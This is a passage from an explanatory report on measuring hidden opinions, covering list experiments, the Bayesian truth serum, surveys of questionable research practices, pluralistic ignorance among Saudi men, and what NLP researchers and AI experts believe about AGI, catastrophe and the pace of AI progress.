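Deflation should also make opposition to authoritarian regimes look rarer on a list, but Blair and colleagues found about 8 points more opposition in list estimates than in direct answers. So deflation can't explain all the results, although random answering might. People who pick numbers at random push a list estimate towards 50 per cent, which lowers the apparent support for a popular ruler and raises the apparent opposition. Fear is still the most natural explanation for at least part of the gap, given what critics of such regimes risk, but the 14-point figure may be too high.

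### A starting estimate for expert opinion

The best evidence comes from studies that check answers against records, but these studies are a poor guide to what experts will say about a controversial question in their field. The records cover things like taxes, benefits, convictions and votes. Many of these involve crimes or civic duties, so respondents have unusually strong reasons to lie. Tax evaders also know that they evaded tax, whereas an expert may have no settled view on whether a technology is dangerous, and small changes in wording can change her sincere answer. Almost everyone agrees that fraud is shameful, but an opinion that embarrasses an expert in one department may impress people in another.

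Blair and colleagues' results on attitudes are a closer comparison, though none of their categories covers experts. Misreporting averaged 3.5 points across all understated items and was near zero for prejudice. Respondents to an anonymous web survey have no interviewer to impress, which should keep the bias small. But experts in a small field may worry that their job title and country are enough to identify them.

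As a starting estimate, an anonymous direct question understates an unpopular expert opinion by about 3 to 5 percentage points, though anything from 0 to 10 would not be surprising. If 40 per cent of experts admit to the view, the true figure is probably in the low to mid forties. This is a judgement based on other populations, and evidence about the particular field should quickly override it. If respondents believe their employer can read their answers, the 8 to 14 points found under authoritarian regimes are a better starting estimate.

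The correction should be smaller for rare views. If 3 per cent of experts admit to a view, adding 5 points would imply that five out of every eight experts who hold it lied on an anonymous form. That can happen, as the tax evaders show, but the experts would need a strong reason to lie.

These figures measure the error in confidential answers, which is only part of the difference between public statements and private beliefs. Most of the studies compared one confidential method with another and did not publish anyone's views by name. If 40 per cent of experts hold an opinion, 36 per cent admit to it anonymously and 15 per cent will say it under their own names, the anonymous survey is off by 4 points, while the gap between anonymous and public answers is 21 points. A small sensitivity bias is therefore a reason to trust the anonymous survey, but it doesn't show how freely the same experts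 speak in public.

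## Bayesian truth serum and the surveys of questionable research practices

List experiments and randomized response are meant to make honest answers safe. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, proposed rewarding honest answers with a scoring rule called the Bayesian truth serum. It gives higher scores to answers that turn out to be more common than respondents collectively predicted. Researchers don't need a record to check the answers against, so in principle they can use it for opinions as well as secrets.

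### How the score works

Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what percentage of respondents will choose each answer. Her score has two parts, which Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, set out in full. The information score for answer k is

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ)

where x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who gave that answer and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. (The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so predictions of 10 and 40 per cent give 20 per cent, not 25.)

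Suppose a large group of engineers answers the question "Do you doubt the June date?" and predicts how the group will answer. On average, they predict that 20 per cent will say "yes", but 30 per cent do. Each engineer who said "yes" scores log(0.30/0.20), or 0.41. The other 70 per cent said "no", compared with a predicted 80 per cent, so they each score log(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. The minority answer scores higher because it was more common than the group predicted.

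The other part rewards good predictions. If a respondent predicted the share yₖ for answer k, she gets

α Σ x̄ₖ log(yₖ / x̄ₖ)

where the sum runs over all the answers and α sets how much predictions count. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other prediction scores less. With α = 1, an engineer who predicted 20 per cent "yes" and 80 per cent "no" loses 0.03, and one who guessed 50–50 loses 0.08.

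### Why honesty should pay

A simpler rule would pay people for giving the same answer as someone else, but would encourage them to give the most obvious answer. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a player who earns points when her label for a picture matches a stranger's. She recognizes an Iberian lynx but types "lynx" because the stranger probably won't know the species.

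Prelec's rule avoids this by comparing answers with predictions, and it relies on people treating their own opinions as evidence about other people's. Suppose a firm has two equally common kinds of department. In a cautious department 60 per cent of the engineers doubt the June date, and in a confident one 20 per cent do. The engineers don't know which kind they work in. By Bayes' rule, an engineer who has doubts puts the chance that her department is cautious at 75 per cent, and expects half of her colleagues to share her doubts. An engineer without doubts puts the chance at 33 per cent, and expects a third of her colleagues to have them.

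If everyone makes predictions in this way and the other engineers answer honestly, the information scores are as follows.

| Answer | Score in a cautious department | Score in a confident department | What a doubter expects | What a non-doubter expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I doubt it" | +0.34 | −0.59 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| "June is fine" | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

Both engineers expect to do better by telling the truth. In a large group, the prediction score doesn't change this, because one person's answer hardly affects the percentages she is predicting.

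Honesty is an equilibrium under the Bayesian truth serum: nobody can expect to gain by lying as long as everyone else is honest. This guarantee doesn't hold if others lie. As Lehmann points out, a rule that checks reports against the facts makes honesty the best strategy whatever other people do, so researchers shouldn't use a truth serum when they can check the facts.

The argument also assumes a common prior, meaning that all the engineers start with the same beliefs about how common the two kinds of department are, so their predictions differ only because their own opinions do. Suppose one doubter has other reasons to think her department is confident, and gives only a 10 per cent chance that it is cautious. Her expected score is then −0.50 for admitting her doubts and +0.18 for denying them. With these numbers, honesty gives a doubter the higher expected score only if she thinks her department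 is more than about 55 per cent likely to be cautious. Someone who is convinced that almost nobody shares her view may therefore expect a higher score for hiding it, even though the survey is designed to find people like her.

### Asking psychologists about their own research

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the truth serum in a survey, published in 2012, to estimate how many psychologists had engaged in questionable research practices. These practices, such as dropping inconvenient data, can make a false hypothesis look true without amounting to fraud. The researchers emailed the anonymous survey to 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 (36 per cent) responded. A third of the respondents didn't finish, but the practices appeared in random order, so the researchers could use the incomplete answers too.

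Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not pay respondents for high scores. They promised to donate to charity instead, and randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of the promise. Respondents in the truth serum group chose one of five charities and learned that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were. They didn't see the formula, but they got a link to Prelec's article in *Science*. Respondents in the control group learned only that the researchers would make a donation on their behalf. The researchers did calculate the scores and donate accordingly.

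| Practice | Control group: admitted | Truth serum group: admitted | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's dependent measures | 63.4% | 66.5% | 1.14 |
| Deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance | 55.9% | 58.0% | 1.08 |
| Reporting only studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% | 1.18 |
| Deciding whether to exclude data after seeing the effect on the results | 38.2% | 43.4% | 1.23 |
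| Not reporting all of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% | 0.98 |
| Claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding | 27.0% | 35.0% | 1.45 |
| Rounding down a p-value | 22.0% | 23.3% | 1.07 |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% | 1.57 |
| Claiming without good grounds that demographics don't affect the results | 3.0% | 4.5% | 1.52 |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.75 |

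Excluding the question about falsifying data, the average admission rate was 33.0 per cent in the control group and 36.6 per cent in the truth serum group. This 3.6-point difference is about the size of the misreporting that list experiments find for things people want to hide. After the researchers corrected for making ten comparisons, only two differences were statistically significant, those for stopping data collection early (up 7 points) and for claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding (up 8 points).

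John and her colleagues also found that the incentive raised admissions more for practices that respondents considered harder to defend. We would expect this if the incentive made people more honest, since they have the most reason to lie about the worst practices. But the pattern depends heavily on the item about falsifying data, where the odds ratio of 2.75 reflects a difference of about one percentage point in admission rates. Without that item, the correlation between indefensibility and the incentive's effect was weaker, and chance could explain it.

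The survey's most alarming figures combined admission rates with respondents' guesses about other psychologists. Respondents estimated how many psychologists had engaged in each practice, and how many of those would admit it. The researchers divided the admission rate by the second guess to get another estimate of the true rate. If 20 per cent of psychologists admit to something and respondents think that half of the guilty would admit it, the implied rate is 40 per cent. The researchers then took the geometric mean of the admission rate, the average guess about how many had engaged in the practice, and this calculated rate. For falsified data the result was 9 per cent, although only 1.7 per cent of the truth serum group had admitted it, so most of the increase comes from psychologists' guesses about one another.

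### What an admission means

Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, argue that innocent researchers could truthfully have admitted to several of these practices. A careful psychologist may run dozens of extra checks that journals have no room to print, and so answer "yes" when asked whether she has failed to report all her measures. Most experimenters have also run failed pilot studies that would not interest readers. Some respondents tried to explain themselves in comment boxes, but the survey counted every "yes" the same way. Fiedler and Schwarz also think that respondents who want to be cooperative dislike answering "no" to ten questions in a row.

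They object even more strongly to John and her colleagues' use of the word "prevalence". The survey asked whether psychologists had *ever* done something, which is weak evidence of how often they do it. Nearly everyone has told a lie, but that doesn't make most statements lies. Estimating how common a practice is requires multiplying the share of people who have ever done it by how often those people do it.

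Fiedler and Schwarz made this calculation with answers from 1,138 members of the German Psychological Association. They reworded seven of the ten questions to make them less ambiguous, and asked anyone who said "yes" what percentage of their published findings the practice had affected. Forty-seven per cent had claimed at least once to have predicted an unexpected result, but the practice affected only about 10 per cent of findings. Twenty-two per cent had rounded down a p-value at least once, but this affected only 3.9 per cent of findings. Across all ten practices, the share of psychologists who had ever engaged in one was about five times the share of findings affected.

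Admission rates were also lower in Germany than in the United States, but Fiedler and Schwarz decline to explain the difference because they had changed both the country and much of the wording. Franca Agnoli and colleagues repeated the original study with Italian psychologists in 2017, and 47.9 per cent admitted leaving out dependent measures. That is lower than the American rate but far above the German estimate of the share of findings the practice affects, which was below 10 per cent.

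John and her colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote that their main survey could not distinguish a habitual offender from someone who did something once. To help with this, they ran a smaller survey, asking 133 people at a conference about 25 practices. Some could answer only "yes" or "no", while others could choose "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently". People with four options admitted to an average of 6.0 practices, compared with 3.8 for those with two, and most of their admissions were "once or twice". Apparently, many people who have done something once think "no" is the truthful answer. Offering more options raised admissions by about 9 percentage points per practice, more than twice as much as the truth serum had.

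These objections mostly concern how many psychologists behave badly. They matter less for the comparison between the truth serum and control groups, who answered identical questions and had the same opportunity to misread them. Because the groups were randomly assigned, the comparison still supports the conclusion that the message about truthfulness raised some admissions. It doesn't show which part of the message was responsible. John and her colleagues acknowledge that the truth serum group received both a request to be honest and a reward for honesty, and that they could not separate the two.

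### Later tests of the truth serum

Respondents in these surveys don't know the formula, so it can influence them only if they trust the researchers' promise that honest answers earn more. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested whether the promise changes answers and, if so, whether the cause might simply be the chance to earn more money than usual or the need to think about what other people believe.

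They assigned 706 people in Britain to four groups. One group received the truth serum, with a £1 bonus for the top-scoring third. A second group could win the same bonus for "quality" answers, with no mention of truth-telling. A third group predicted other people's answers alongside their own, with no bonus, and a control group received only the basic payment. Everyone rated seven statements on subjects such as torture, free will and modesty. Schoenegger had previously found that the truth serum changed the answers to four of these statements. The new study was a registered report, meaning that its plan, including the tests the researchers would run, went through peer review before they collected any data.

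This time the truth serum group didn't differ significantly from the control group on any of the seven statements, though the difference on one only just missed the cut-off. The main analysis found a few differences between other pairs of groups, which might mean that predicting other people's answers changes one's own. But these differences disappeared in additional tests, one of which allowed for chance variation in both groups being compared. Schoenegger and Verheyen treat the result as a failure to replicate, but note that their study could have missed small effects. They also had no group that received the truth-telling message without the scoring, so we can't tell which of the two matters.

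Views about free will are hardly embarrassing, so perhaps there was little dishonesty to remove. Neville and Williams chose more sensitive statements for their registered report, including "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups" and claims that older workers are less productive. They recruited 877 people from six English-speaking countries and predicted that the truth serum would make them agree more with such statements. One of the two truth serum groups received part of its bonus halfway through, to convince participants that the payments were real.

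The results went in the opposite direction. On a scale from 10 to 50, where higher scores mean more agreement with the undesirable statements, the control group averaged 25.0 and the two truth serum groups 23.1 and 22.9. The early bonus made no noticeable difference. People who hear that an algorithm will judge how truthful they are may feel watched and take more care to seem decent. Or the truth serum may have worked as intended, and people who stopped to think found that they disagreed with the statements. Neville and Williams admit they may also have misjudged which answers their participants considered respectable. Without a record of what people privately believed, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

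The truth serum has done better in some other tests. It performed well in Frank and colleagues' large online experiments with coin flips and dice rolls, where researchers can detect lying in the group as a whole because they know how often each outcome should occur. Weaver and Prelec found that people became more truthful when they received feedback on their earnings, presumably because they could see that honesty paid. A survey that calculates bonuses only after it closes cannot offer this feedback.

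Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of rewarding honesty without checking answers and concluded that the evidence for them is sparse and generally weak, and that nobody can yet recommend them for science, policy or business. This is partly because most of the methods are too complicated to explain to respondents. Lehmann's conclusion seems fair for the truth serum too. John and her colleagues' result is still the best evidence that it can help surveys uncover professional secrets. Their respondents were scientists, who may have been more impressed by an article in *Science* than online participants were by a description of one. But the result comes from one experiment with clear effects on two of ten questions, and the only registered report on sensitive opinions found the reverse.

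### Other ways of asking scientists

In the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity, published in 2022, Gowri Gopalakrishna and colleagues collected answers from about 6,800 researchers in all fields at institutions in the Netherlands. They asked about fabrication and falsification using randomized response, a method that hides individual answers, and asked directly about less serious practices. They estimated that about 8 per cent of researchers had fabricated or falsified data at least once in the previous three years, and about half said they frequently engaged in at least one of the less serious practices.

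The Dutch survey's 8 per cent covers only three years, yet it is much higher than the 1.7 per cent of American psychologists who admitted to ever having falsified data. Randomized response may have encouraged more people to confess, but the Dutch survey also included other disciplines and asked about fabrication as well as falsification. Careless answers could also have raised the figure, as they probably did in the crosswise estimates for Chagas disease.

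Fox, Honeycutt and Jussim used several methods to estimate how many psychologists on the faculty of American universities had used questionable research practices in the previous twelve months. About 18 per cent admitted it when asked directly. A list experiment put the figure at about 10 per cent, and a method based on how many users people knew among their colleagues put it at about 24 per cent. If the 18 per cent were telling the truth, the list experiment's estimate was too low, and less accurate than the direct question's, even though the list experiment offered respondents more protection. The method based on colleagues doesn't require anyone to confess, but it depends on how much people know about their colleagues' research practices.

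All three figures are far below the 94 per cent of respondents in the truth serum group who admitted to at least one of John and her colleagues' ten practices. The period covered must explain some of the difference, since a whole career offers more opportunities than one year. The estimates from the three methods that Fox and colleagues used differ from one another by at most 14 points, while the two surveys differ by about 76. So the practices researchers ask about and the period they cover can matter much more than how they protect or reward respondents.

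### From past behaviour to forecasts

A psychologist who falsified data knows that she did it, but an AI researcher estimating the chance of human extinction has no comparable fact to admit. She may never have put a number on it, and might honestly say 5 per cent on Monday and 10 per cent on Thursday. A reward for honesty can't recover a private number that she doesn't have. The task of predicting colleagues' answers may even influence her own, if it makes her reconsider.

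The assumption of a common prior is also hard to defend for this subject. AI researchers disagree about the risk, and because they mix with different people, they have different impressions of what the rest of the field thinks. A researcher in a department where everyone laughs at talk of extinction may privately take it seriously and be quite sure she is unusual. Like the doubter who was convinced that her department was confident, she would expect a better score for giving the popular answer. If she is wrong about her colleagues, her honest answer would have scored better under the truth serum, but she has to answer before she can learn what they think.

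The truth serum does have one advantage over ordinary forecasting prizes. It pays as soon as the survey closes, whereas they pay when predictions come true, and nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Lehmann makes the same point about a manager who asks employees how likely the firm is to go bankrupt. If the firm can pay them only when it survives, they should all say that the risk is zero.

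Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, also lets researchers pay forecasters immediately. In the basic form, researchers divide forecasters into groups and reward each group for how close its median forecast comes to another group's median. The team tested a variation with 1,284 people recruited online, who made ten forecasts. Some earned more for matching the predictions of a panel of especially skilled forecasters, some for matching what actually happened, and some received no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third.

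This is encouraging for anyone who wants careful forecasts about questions that nobody can check for decades, but it is much less useful for detecting conformity. A forecaster who privately puts the risk of extinction at 30 per cent, and expects the other group's median to be 3 per cent, has a financial reason to report 3 per cent instead. Lehmann raises a similar worry that experts may hold back what they alone know, since the other group's forecast is unlikely to reflect it. A forecaster who thinks the others are well informed may sincerely move towards their view, but the survey would record the same 3 per cent whether or not she had changed her mind.

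A survey of AI researchers could still borrow John and her colleagues' experimental design. It would ask everyone whether the chance of extinction is at least 10 per cent, and promise a random half that more truthful answers would lead to a larger donation to charity. If the promise had the same effect as it did on the psychologists, about 3.6 percentage points, the survey would need roughly 3,000 people in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because researchers who felt judged by an algorithm might choose the answer they thought sounded more responsible.

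## Surveys of what people think their colleagues believe

The Bayesian truth serum uses people's predictions about one another to score their answers, but the predictions are also evidence on their own. Suppose a researcher asks all the engineers in a department, on an unsigned form, whether they doubt the June date and what percentage of their colleagues doubt it. Their guesses about their colleagues are second-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about what other people believe. If 70 per cent have doubts and the average guess is 30 per cent, the department shows pluralistic ignorance, and most of the doubters probably think they are in a minority.

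Comparing people's guesses about their colleagues' beliefs with the survey tally does not measure the gap between what people say in private and in public. The ten engineers who agreed over lunch that June was hopeless would all guess correctly, but would still tell the boss that June was fine. A wrong guess may mean that colleagues are hiding their views, but it may also mean that the person guessing has never wondered what her colleagues think.

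### Student drinking and Saudi wives

The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller made the method well known in 1993 by asking Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable the average student was. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) reports the usual result, that most students think their peers are more comfortable with drinking than they are themselves. If the students answer honestly, they must be wrong as a group, because they are one another's peers.

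Survey respondents may not answer honestly about themselves. The Society Pages, a sociology website, reports that 21.1 per cent of students said they had drunk alcohol 10 to 29 times in the last month, while students thought that over half of their peers drank that often. The site notes that students may be under-reporting their own drinking, in which case their guesses about their peers could be closer to the truth. Anyone who claims to have found pluralistic ignorance has to show that people's answers about themselves are accurate.

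*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports a survey of 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men met at a hotel in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city, and the average man knew 15 of the other 29. They answered anonymously on their phones, and alternate chairs faced backwards so that nobody could see his neighbour's screen. Asked whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, 87 per cent said yes. The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men guessed too low.

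In a separate national survey of about 1,500 young married men, 82 per cent agreed with the statement when asked directly, and a list experiment put support at 80 per cent. So the men don't seem to have exaggerated their support to please the researchers. The team also checked whether respondents thought others would answer dishonestly, but their guesses about other men's true opinions were almost the same as their guesses about other men's answers. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of male and female students at King Saud University, largely replicated the underestimate, although questions about how a mother's job affects her family showed quite different patterns.

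### What happened when the men learned the truth

Bursztyn and his co-authors showed a random half of the men in their Riyadh experiment a chart of how their own group had answered a question about women working. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Of the men who had seen the chart, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Nearly all of these men already approved of women working, so the chart mostly changed what they expected other men to think of them rather than their own views.

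The increase came from men who had guessed too low. Their sign-up rate rose from 21 to 34 per cent, while the rate among those who had guessed too high hardly changed. We would expect this if the misperception had been holding back those men who guessed too low, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the others. For job interviews, the figures were 6 per cent and 1 per cent. For employment outside the home, they were 9 per cent and 7 per cent, a difference too small to rule out chance. The husbands reported all this by telephone, and a man who has learned that his neighbours approve of working women may also be more willing to say that his wife is looking for work.

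A second experiment avoids that problem. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between making calls from home and interviewing people in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. It told a random group of them that 82 per cent of young married men supported women working outside the home. Thirty-three per cent of the women who heard this chose the malls, compared with 18 per cent of the rest. More of them also turned up to do the work, according to the company's records.

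These experiments show that a mistaken second-order belief can make people conform, but they provide less evidence about where the mistake came from. In a further national survey, Bursztyn and colleagues found large misperceptions among the many men who said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, but very small ones among those who discussed it often. Fear of disapproval could explain the silence, but it could also be that labour policy rarely comes up in most people's conversations.

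### Guesses that drift towards 50 per cent

Average answers in second-order surveys can't distinguish people who have no idea what their colleagues think from people whose colleagues have misled them.

Suppose 80 per cent of a department doubts the June date. Half of the engineers know this and say 80. The other half have no idea and say 50, as people often do when they have no idea. The average guess is 65 per cent, so the department appears to underestimate its own doubts by 15 points, although nobody has hidden anything or felt any pressure. In general, if a share g of respondents guess 50 and everyone else knows the true percentage p, then

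average guess − p = g(50 − p)

The average estimate is too low when p is above 50, too high when p is below 50, and correct only when p is 50. Majority views therefore look more widely held than people realize, and minority views look as if vocal supporters have led people to overestimate their popularity. If p is 20 and half of the respondents are guessing, the average estimate is 35, which is 15 points too high.

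For the men in Riyadh, p was 87 and the average guess was 63, so g, the share who answered 50, would have to be 0.65. But if about two thirds of them had answered 50, the median guess would also have been 50, and it was 67. A weaker pull towards 50 could still explain part of the error. This doesn't undermine the experiment, because a man who guesses low out of ignorance may be just as worried about his neighbours as one who guesses low because they have all kept quiet.

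### Judging others by oneself

People also tend to assume that others agree with them. Psychologists call this false consensus, although some of it is the reasonable inference that the truth serum relies on. In Riyadh, men who supported women working guessed on average that 18.7 of the other 29 men supported it too, while opponents guessed that 13.4 did.

False consensus and pluralistic ignorance can occur together. The supporters expected more agreement than the opponents did, but even they guessed only about 64 per cent when the true figure was 87. Seth Wynes and colleagues surveyed 211 Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change authors and found that their own expectations of future warming correlated strongly with what they thought their colleagues expected. Those with extreme views thought they were closer to the average than they were. Matto Mildenberger and Dustin Tingley found both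 errors when they surveyed members of the public, political elites and scholars in the United States and China. People projected their own views on climate change onto others, and all the groups underestimated how many people held pro-climate views.

An average guess can hide differences between people on each side of a question. Suppose 80 per cent of a field holds a view. If those who hold it guess 75 per cent and the rest guess 45, the average is 69, which looks like mild pluralistic ignorance even though the majority is off by only 5 points and the minority by 35. Researchers should therefore report the two groups' guesses separately. It matters much more for conformity if the people who hold a seemingly unpopular view think they are alone than if others think so.

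Another error arises when people guess about one group and their guesses are compared with the views of a different group. Suppose 40 per cent of a profession worries about some technology, but the worried are more likely to answer questionnaires about it and so make up 60 per cent of respondents. If every respondent correctly guesses 40 per cent for the profession, a researcher who compares that guess with the 60 per cent will wrongly conclude that the profession underestimates its own worry by 20 points.

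### What philosophers think philosophers think

Academics often appeal to what their field believes, which gives them an unusual interest in such surveys. Bourget and Chalmers note in *Philosophers on Philosophy* that philosophers use such claims to justify which views deserve to be taken seriously. They suspected that a field's received wisdom may rest on "what most people think most people think", and in 2009 they set out to check.

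Bourget and Chalmers's *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* reports on a survey that asked for views on 30 central questions in philosophy. The target group was 1,974 philosophers at 99 leading departments, of whom 931 (47 per cent) responded. In a "metasurvey" that ran alongside it, people predicted the results. According to PhilPapers, the online philosophy index behind both surveys, 727 people took the metasurvey, including 438 professional philosophers and holders of doctorates. Bourget and Chalmers concluded that philosophers have quite inaccurate beliefs about how views are distributed in their profession.

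Philosophers have little to gain financially from endorsing the majority view on free will, and they win attention by disagreeing. Conformity may still play some part, but philosophers can evidently misjudge what their colleagues believe even when they have little fear of dissenting. These low stakes make philosophy a useful comparison for fields where people have more to lose.

### The NLP Community Metasurvey

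The closest equivalent in artificial intelligence comes from natural language processing (NLP), the study of computer systems that handle human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues modelled *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) on the philosophers' survey. One of their concerns was that a young researcher might avoid a topic she thinks important because she believes, perhaps wrongly, that the field doesn't value it.

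Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran the survey in May and June 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, so it is now a historical record. In a revised version of the paper (2023), they already wondered whether GPT-4 had changed people's views. The survey is still worth close attention as a test of how well researchers in a technical field knew what their colleagues believed while the subject was becoming controversial.

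The survey's target population was everyone who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of these 6,323 people, 327 (about 5 per cent) completed the survey. Respondents read 32 statements and agreed or disagreed with each, strongly or weakly. They had no neutral option, but they could say that a question was ill-posed, that they knew too little or that they preferred not to answer. At the end of each group of statements, they predicted what percentage of the target population would agree, choosing one of five ranges (0–20, 20–40 and so on).

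The percentages below count only respondents who took a side. The last column uses the formula for guesses that drift towards the middle. It shows what percentage of respondents would have had to guess 50 to produce the error if everyone else had guessed correctly.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average prediction | Would have to guess 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its risks should be a significant priority for the field | 58% | 56% | 25% |
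| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% | 0% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution | 73% | 57% | 70% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% | 7% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% | 91% |
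| The field should give more weight to insights from other disciplines | 82% | 53% | 91% |
| NLP's future effect on the world will be good | 87% | 71% | 43% |
| At least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 will draw clearly on linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | 42% | impossible |
| Explicit representations of linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems | 50% | 38% | impossible |

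The two questions about AGI and the one about catastrophe show little sign of pluralistic ignorance. Respondents disagreed about AGI and knew that they disagreed. On catastrophe, the average prediction of colleagues' answers was off by one point.

That near-perfect match is partly luck. Michael and colleagues counted each predicted range as its midpoint, so if every respondent had correctly chosen "20–40" for the catastrophe statement, the average prediction would have been 30 per cent, below the true figure of 36. The average prediction was 37, so many respondents must have chosen a higher range. If anything, then, they slightly overestimated how many colleagues thought a catastrophe plausible. The average can also be fairly accurate when many individual predictions are far off. On whether governments should regulate NLP, the average prediction was 35 per cent and the true figure 41, yet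 31 per cent of respondents had predicted that fewer than one in five would agree.

Respondents who called themselves completely confident made less accurate predictions than the slightly confident. Their predictions across the whole survey were off by an average of 20.9 points, compared with 18.5 for the slightly confident. In Riyadh, by contrast, more confident men were more accurate, perhaps because the participants were guessing about neighbours they knew.

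### Which of the errors are real

On all twelve statements where at least 70 per cent of respondents took the same side, the average prediction was closer to 50 per cent than the actual share was. Uninformed guessing would produce this pattern, and Michael and colleagues raise it as a possible explanation, along with the possibility that social media make settled questions look controversial. It would therefore be rash to conclude from the figures of 73 and 57 per cent that researchers secretly expected change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution while assuming that their colleagues didn't.

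The error about scaling is harder to dismiss. It was the largest in the survey, and blind guessing could explain it only if nine in ten respondents had guessed. The results on linguistics are stronger evidence still. Respondents estimated 38 per cent where their colleagues were evenly split, and 42 per cent where the actual figure was 61. Blind guessing would have moved the estimates towards 50, not below it, so respondents did underestimate how many colleagues still put their hopes in linguistic theory.

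A skewed sample might account for some of these errors. The United States supplied 58 per cent of respondents but only 35 per cent of the members of the field's professional association, 73 per cent of respondents were academics, and 37 per cent had heard about the survey on Twitter. Those who predicted more support for scaling may have been thinking of colleagues in industry who didn't take the survey. But the sample can't fully explain the error about other disciplines. In the 2022 version of the paper, 85 per cent of academics and 68 per cent of industry researchers wanted more interdisciplinary work, so any mixture of the two groups would have been well above the average prediction of 53 per cent. Place of residence mattered more for other items. 61 per cent of Americans but only 31 per cent of Europeans agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language, so a more representative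 sample might not have shown such a close match between the prediction (49 per cent) and the result (51 per cent).

The survey's wording is also ambiguous, especially in the statement about catastrophe. Michael and colleagues report that some respondents found "all-out nuclear war" too strong and would have agreed with something milder, while others disliked the suggestion that AI systems make decisions at all. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post by one of the team, adds that people read the statement in many ways, including that an AI system might fail in unfamiliar conditions and launch weapons. A commenter there complained that "plausible" could mean a 1 per cent chance to one person and a passable film plot to another. This ambiguity also affects the prediction question. Someone who predicts that 37 per cent will agree may imagine that they all fear a machine takeover, when many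 of them had a software fault in mind.

The researchers suggest reading the answers as something between sincere belief and signalling, because a respondent may tick "agree" to side with a camp or to push back against what she sees as received wisdom. They argue that this should affect answers and predictions equally. That would be true if respondents foresaw how much signalling their colleagues would do.

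### Forecasts of what a panel will say

A more recent panel asks experts to predict one another's judgments because no official statistic could settle some of its questions. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, has surveyed more than 300 experts about AI, including computer scientists, economists, people in the industry and policy specialists. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would say in December 2030 that each one best matched reality. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer.

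The average expert predicted that 23 per cent of panellists would choose the rapid scenario and 28 per cent the slow one. The institute first reported these figures as the chances that experts gave to rapid and slow progress. Critics objected that a scenario can match reality better than the other two without coming true. More seriously, a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote may be 90 per cent sure that the candidate will win. The institute accepted the criticism and reworded its report.

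An expert's expected share can be far from the share she thinks most likely. For example, an expert might give rapid progress a 30 per cent chance, and expect 80 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5 per cent if it doesn't. Her expected share is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 5, or 27.5 per cent, but the single most likely share is 5 per cent, and she could reasonably give either as her answer. A second expert, who is certain that exactly a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid", would answer 25 per cent. That is close to the first expert's expected share, even though the second expert sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid".

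These predictions can't yet reveal pluralistic ignorance, because they concern what panellists will say in 2030, after seeing how AI has developed. If the predictions turn out wrong, the experts may have misjudged the technology rather than one another. Like reciprocal scoring, the format could also introduce conformity, since an expert who thinks her colleagues will be reluctant to call anything "rapid" should lower her answer.

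Predictions of an average are harder to interpret than predictions of a share, because a few high answers can pull up a mean. In the forum thread *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a reader estimated about a 4 per cent chance that too little safety research would drastically reduce the value of the future, and predicted a mean of 14 per cent and a median of 6 per cent among those surveyed. The reader's own estimate was far below the predicted mean but only slightly below the predicted median.

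### When a wrong guess is evidence of conformity

A misperception should count as evidence of conformity if it leans towards the view that people are rewarded for expressing, and if blind guessing can't explain its size or direction. People who hold the underestimated view should also make the error, and more so where the subject is seldom discussed. The Saudi findings meet most of these conditions, and the experiments also show that people behave differently once they learn what others actually believe.

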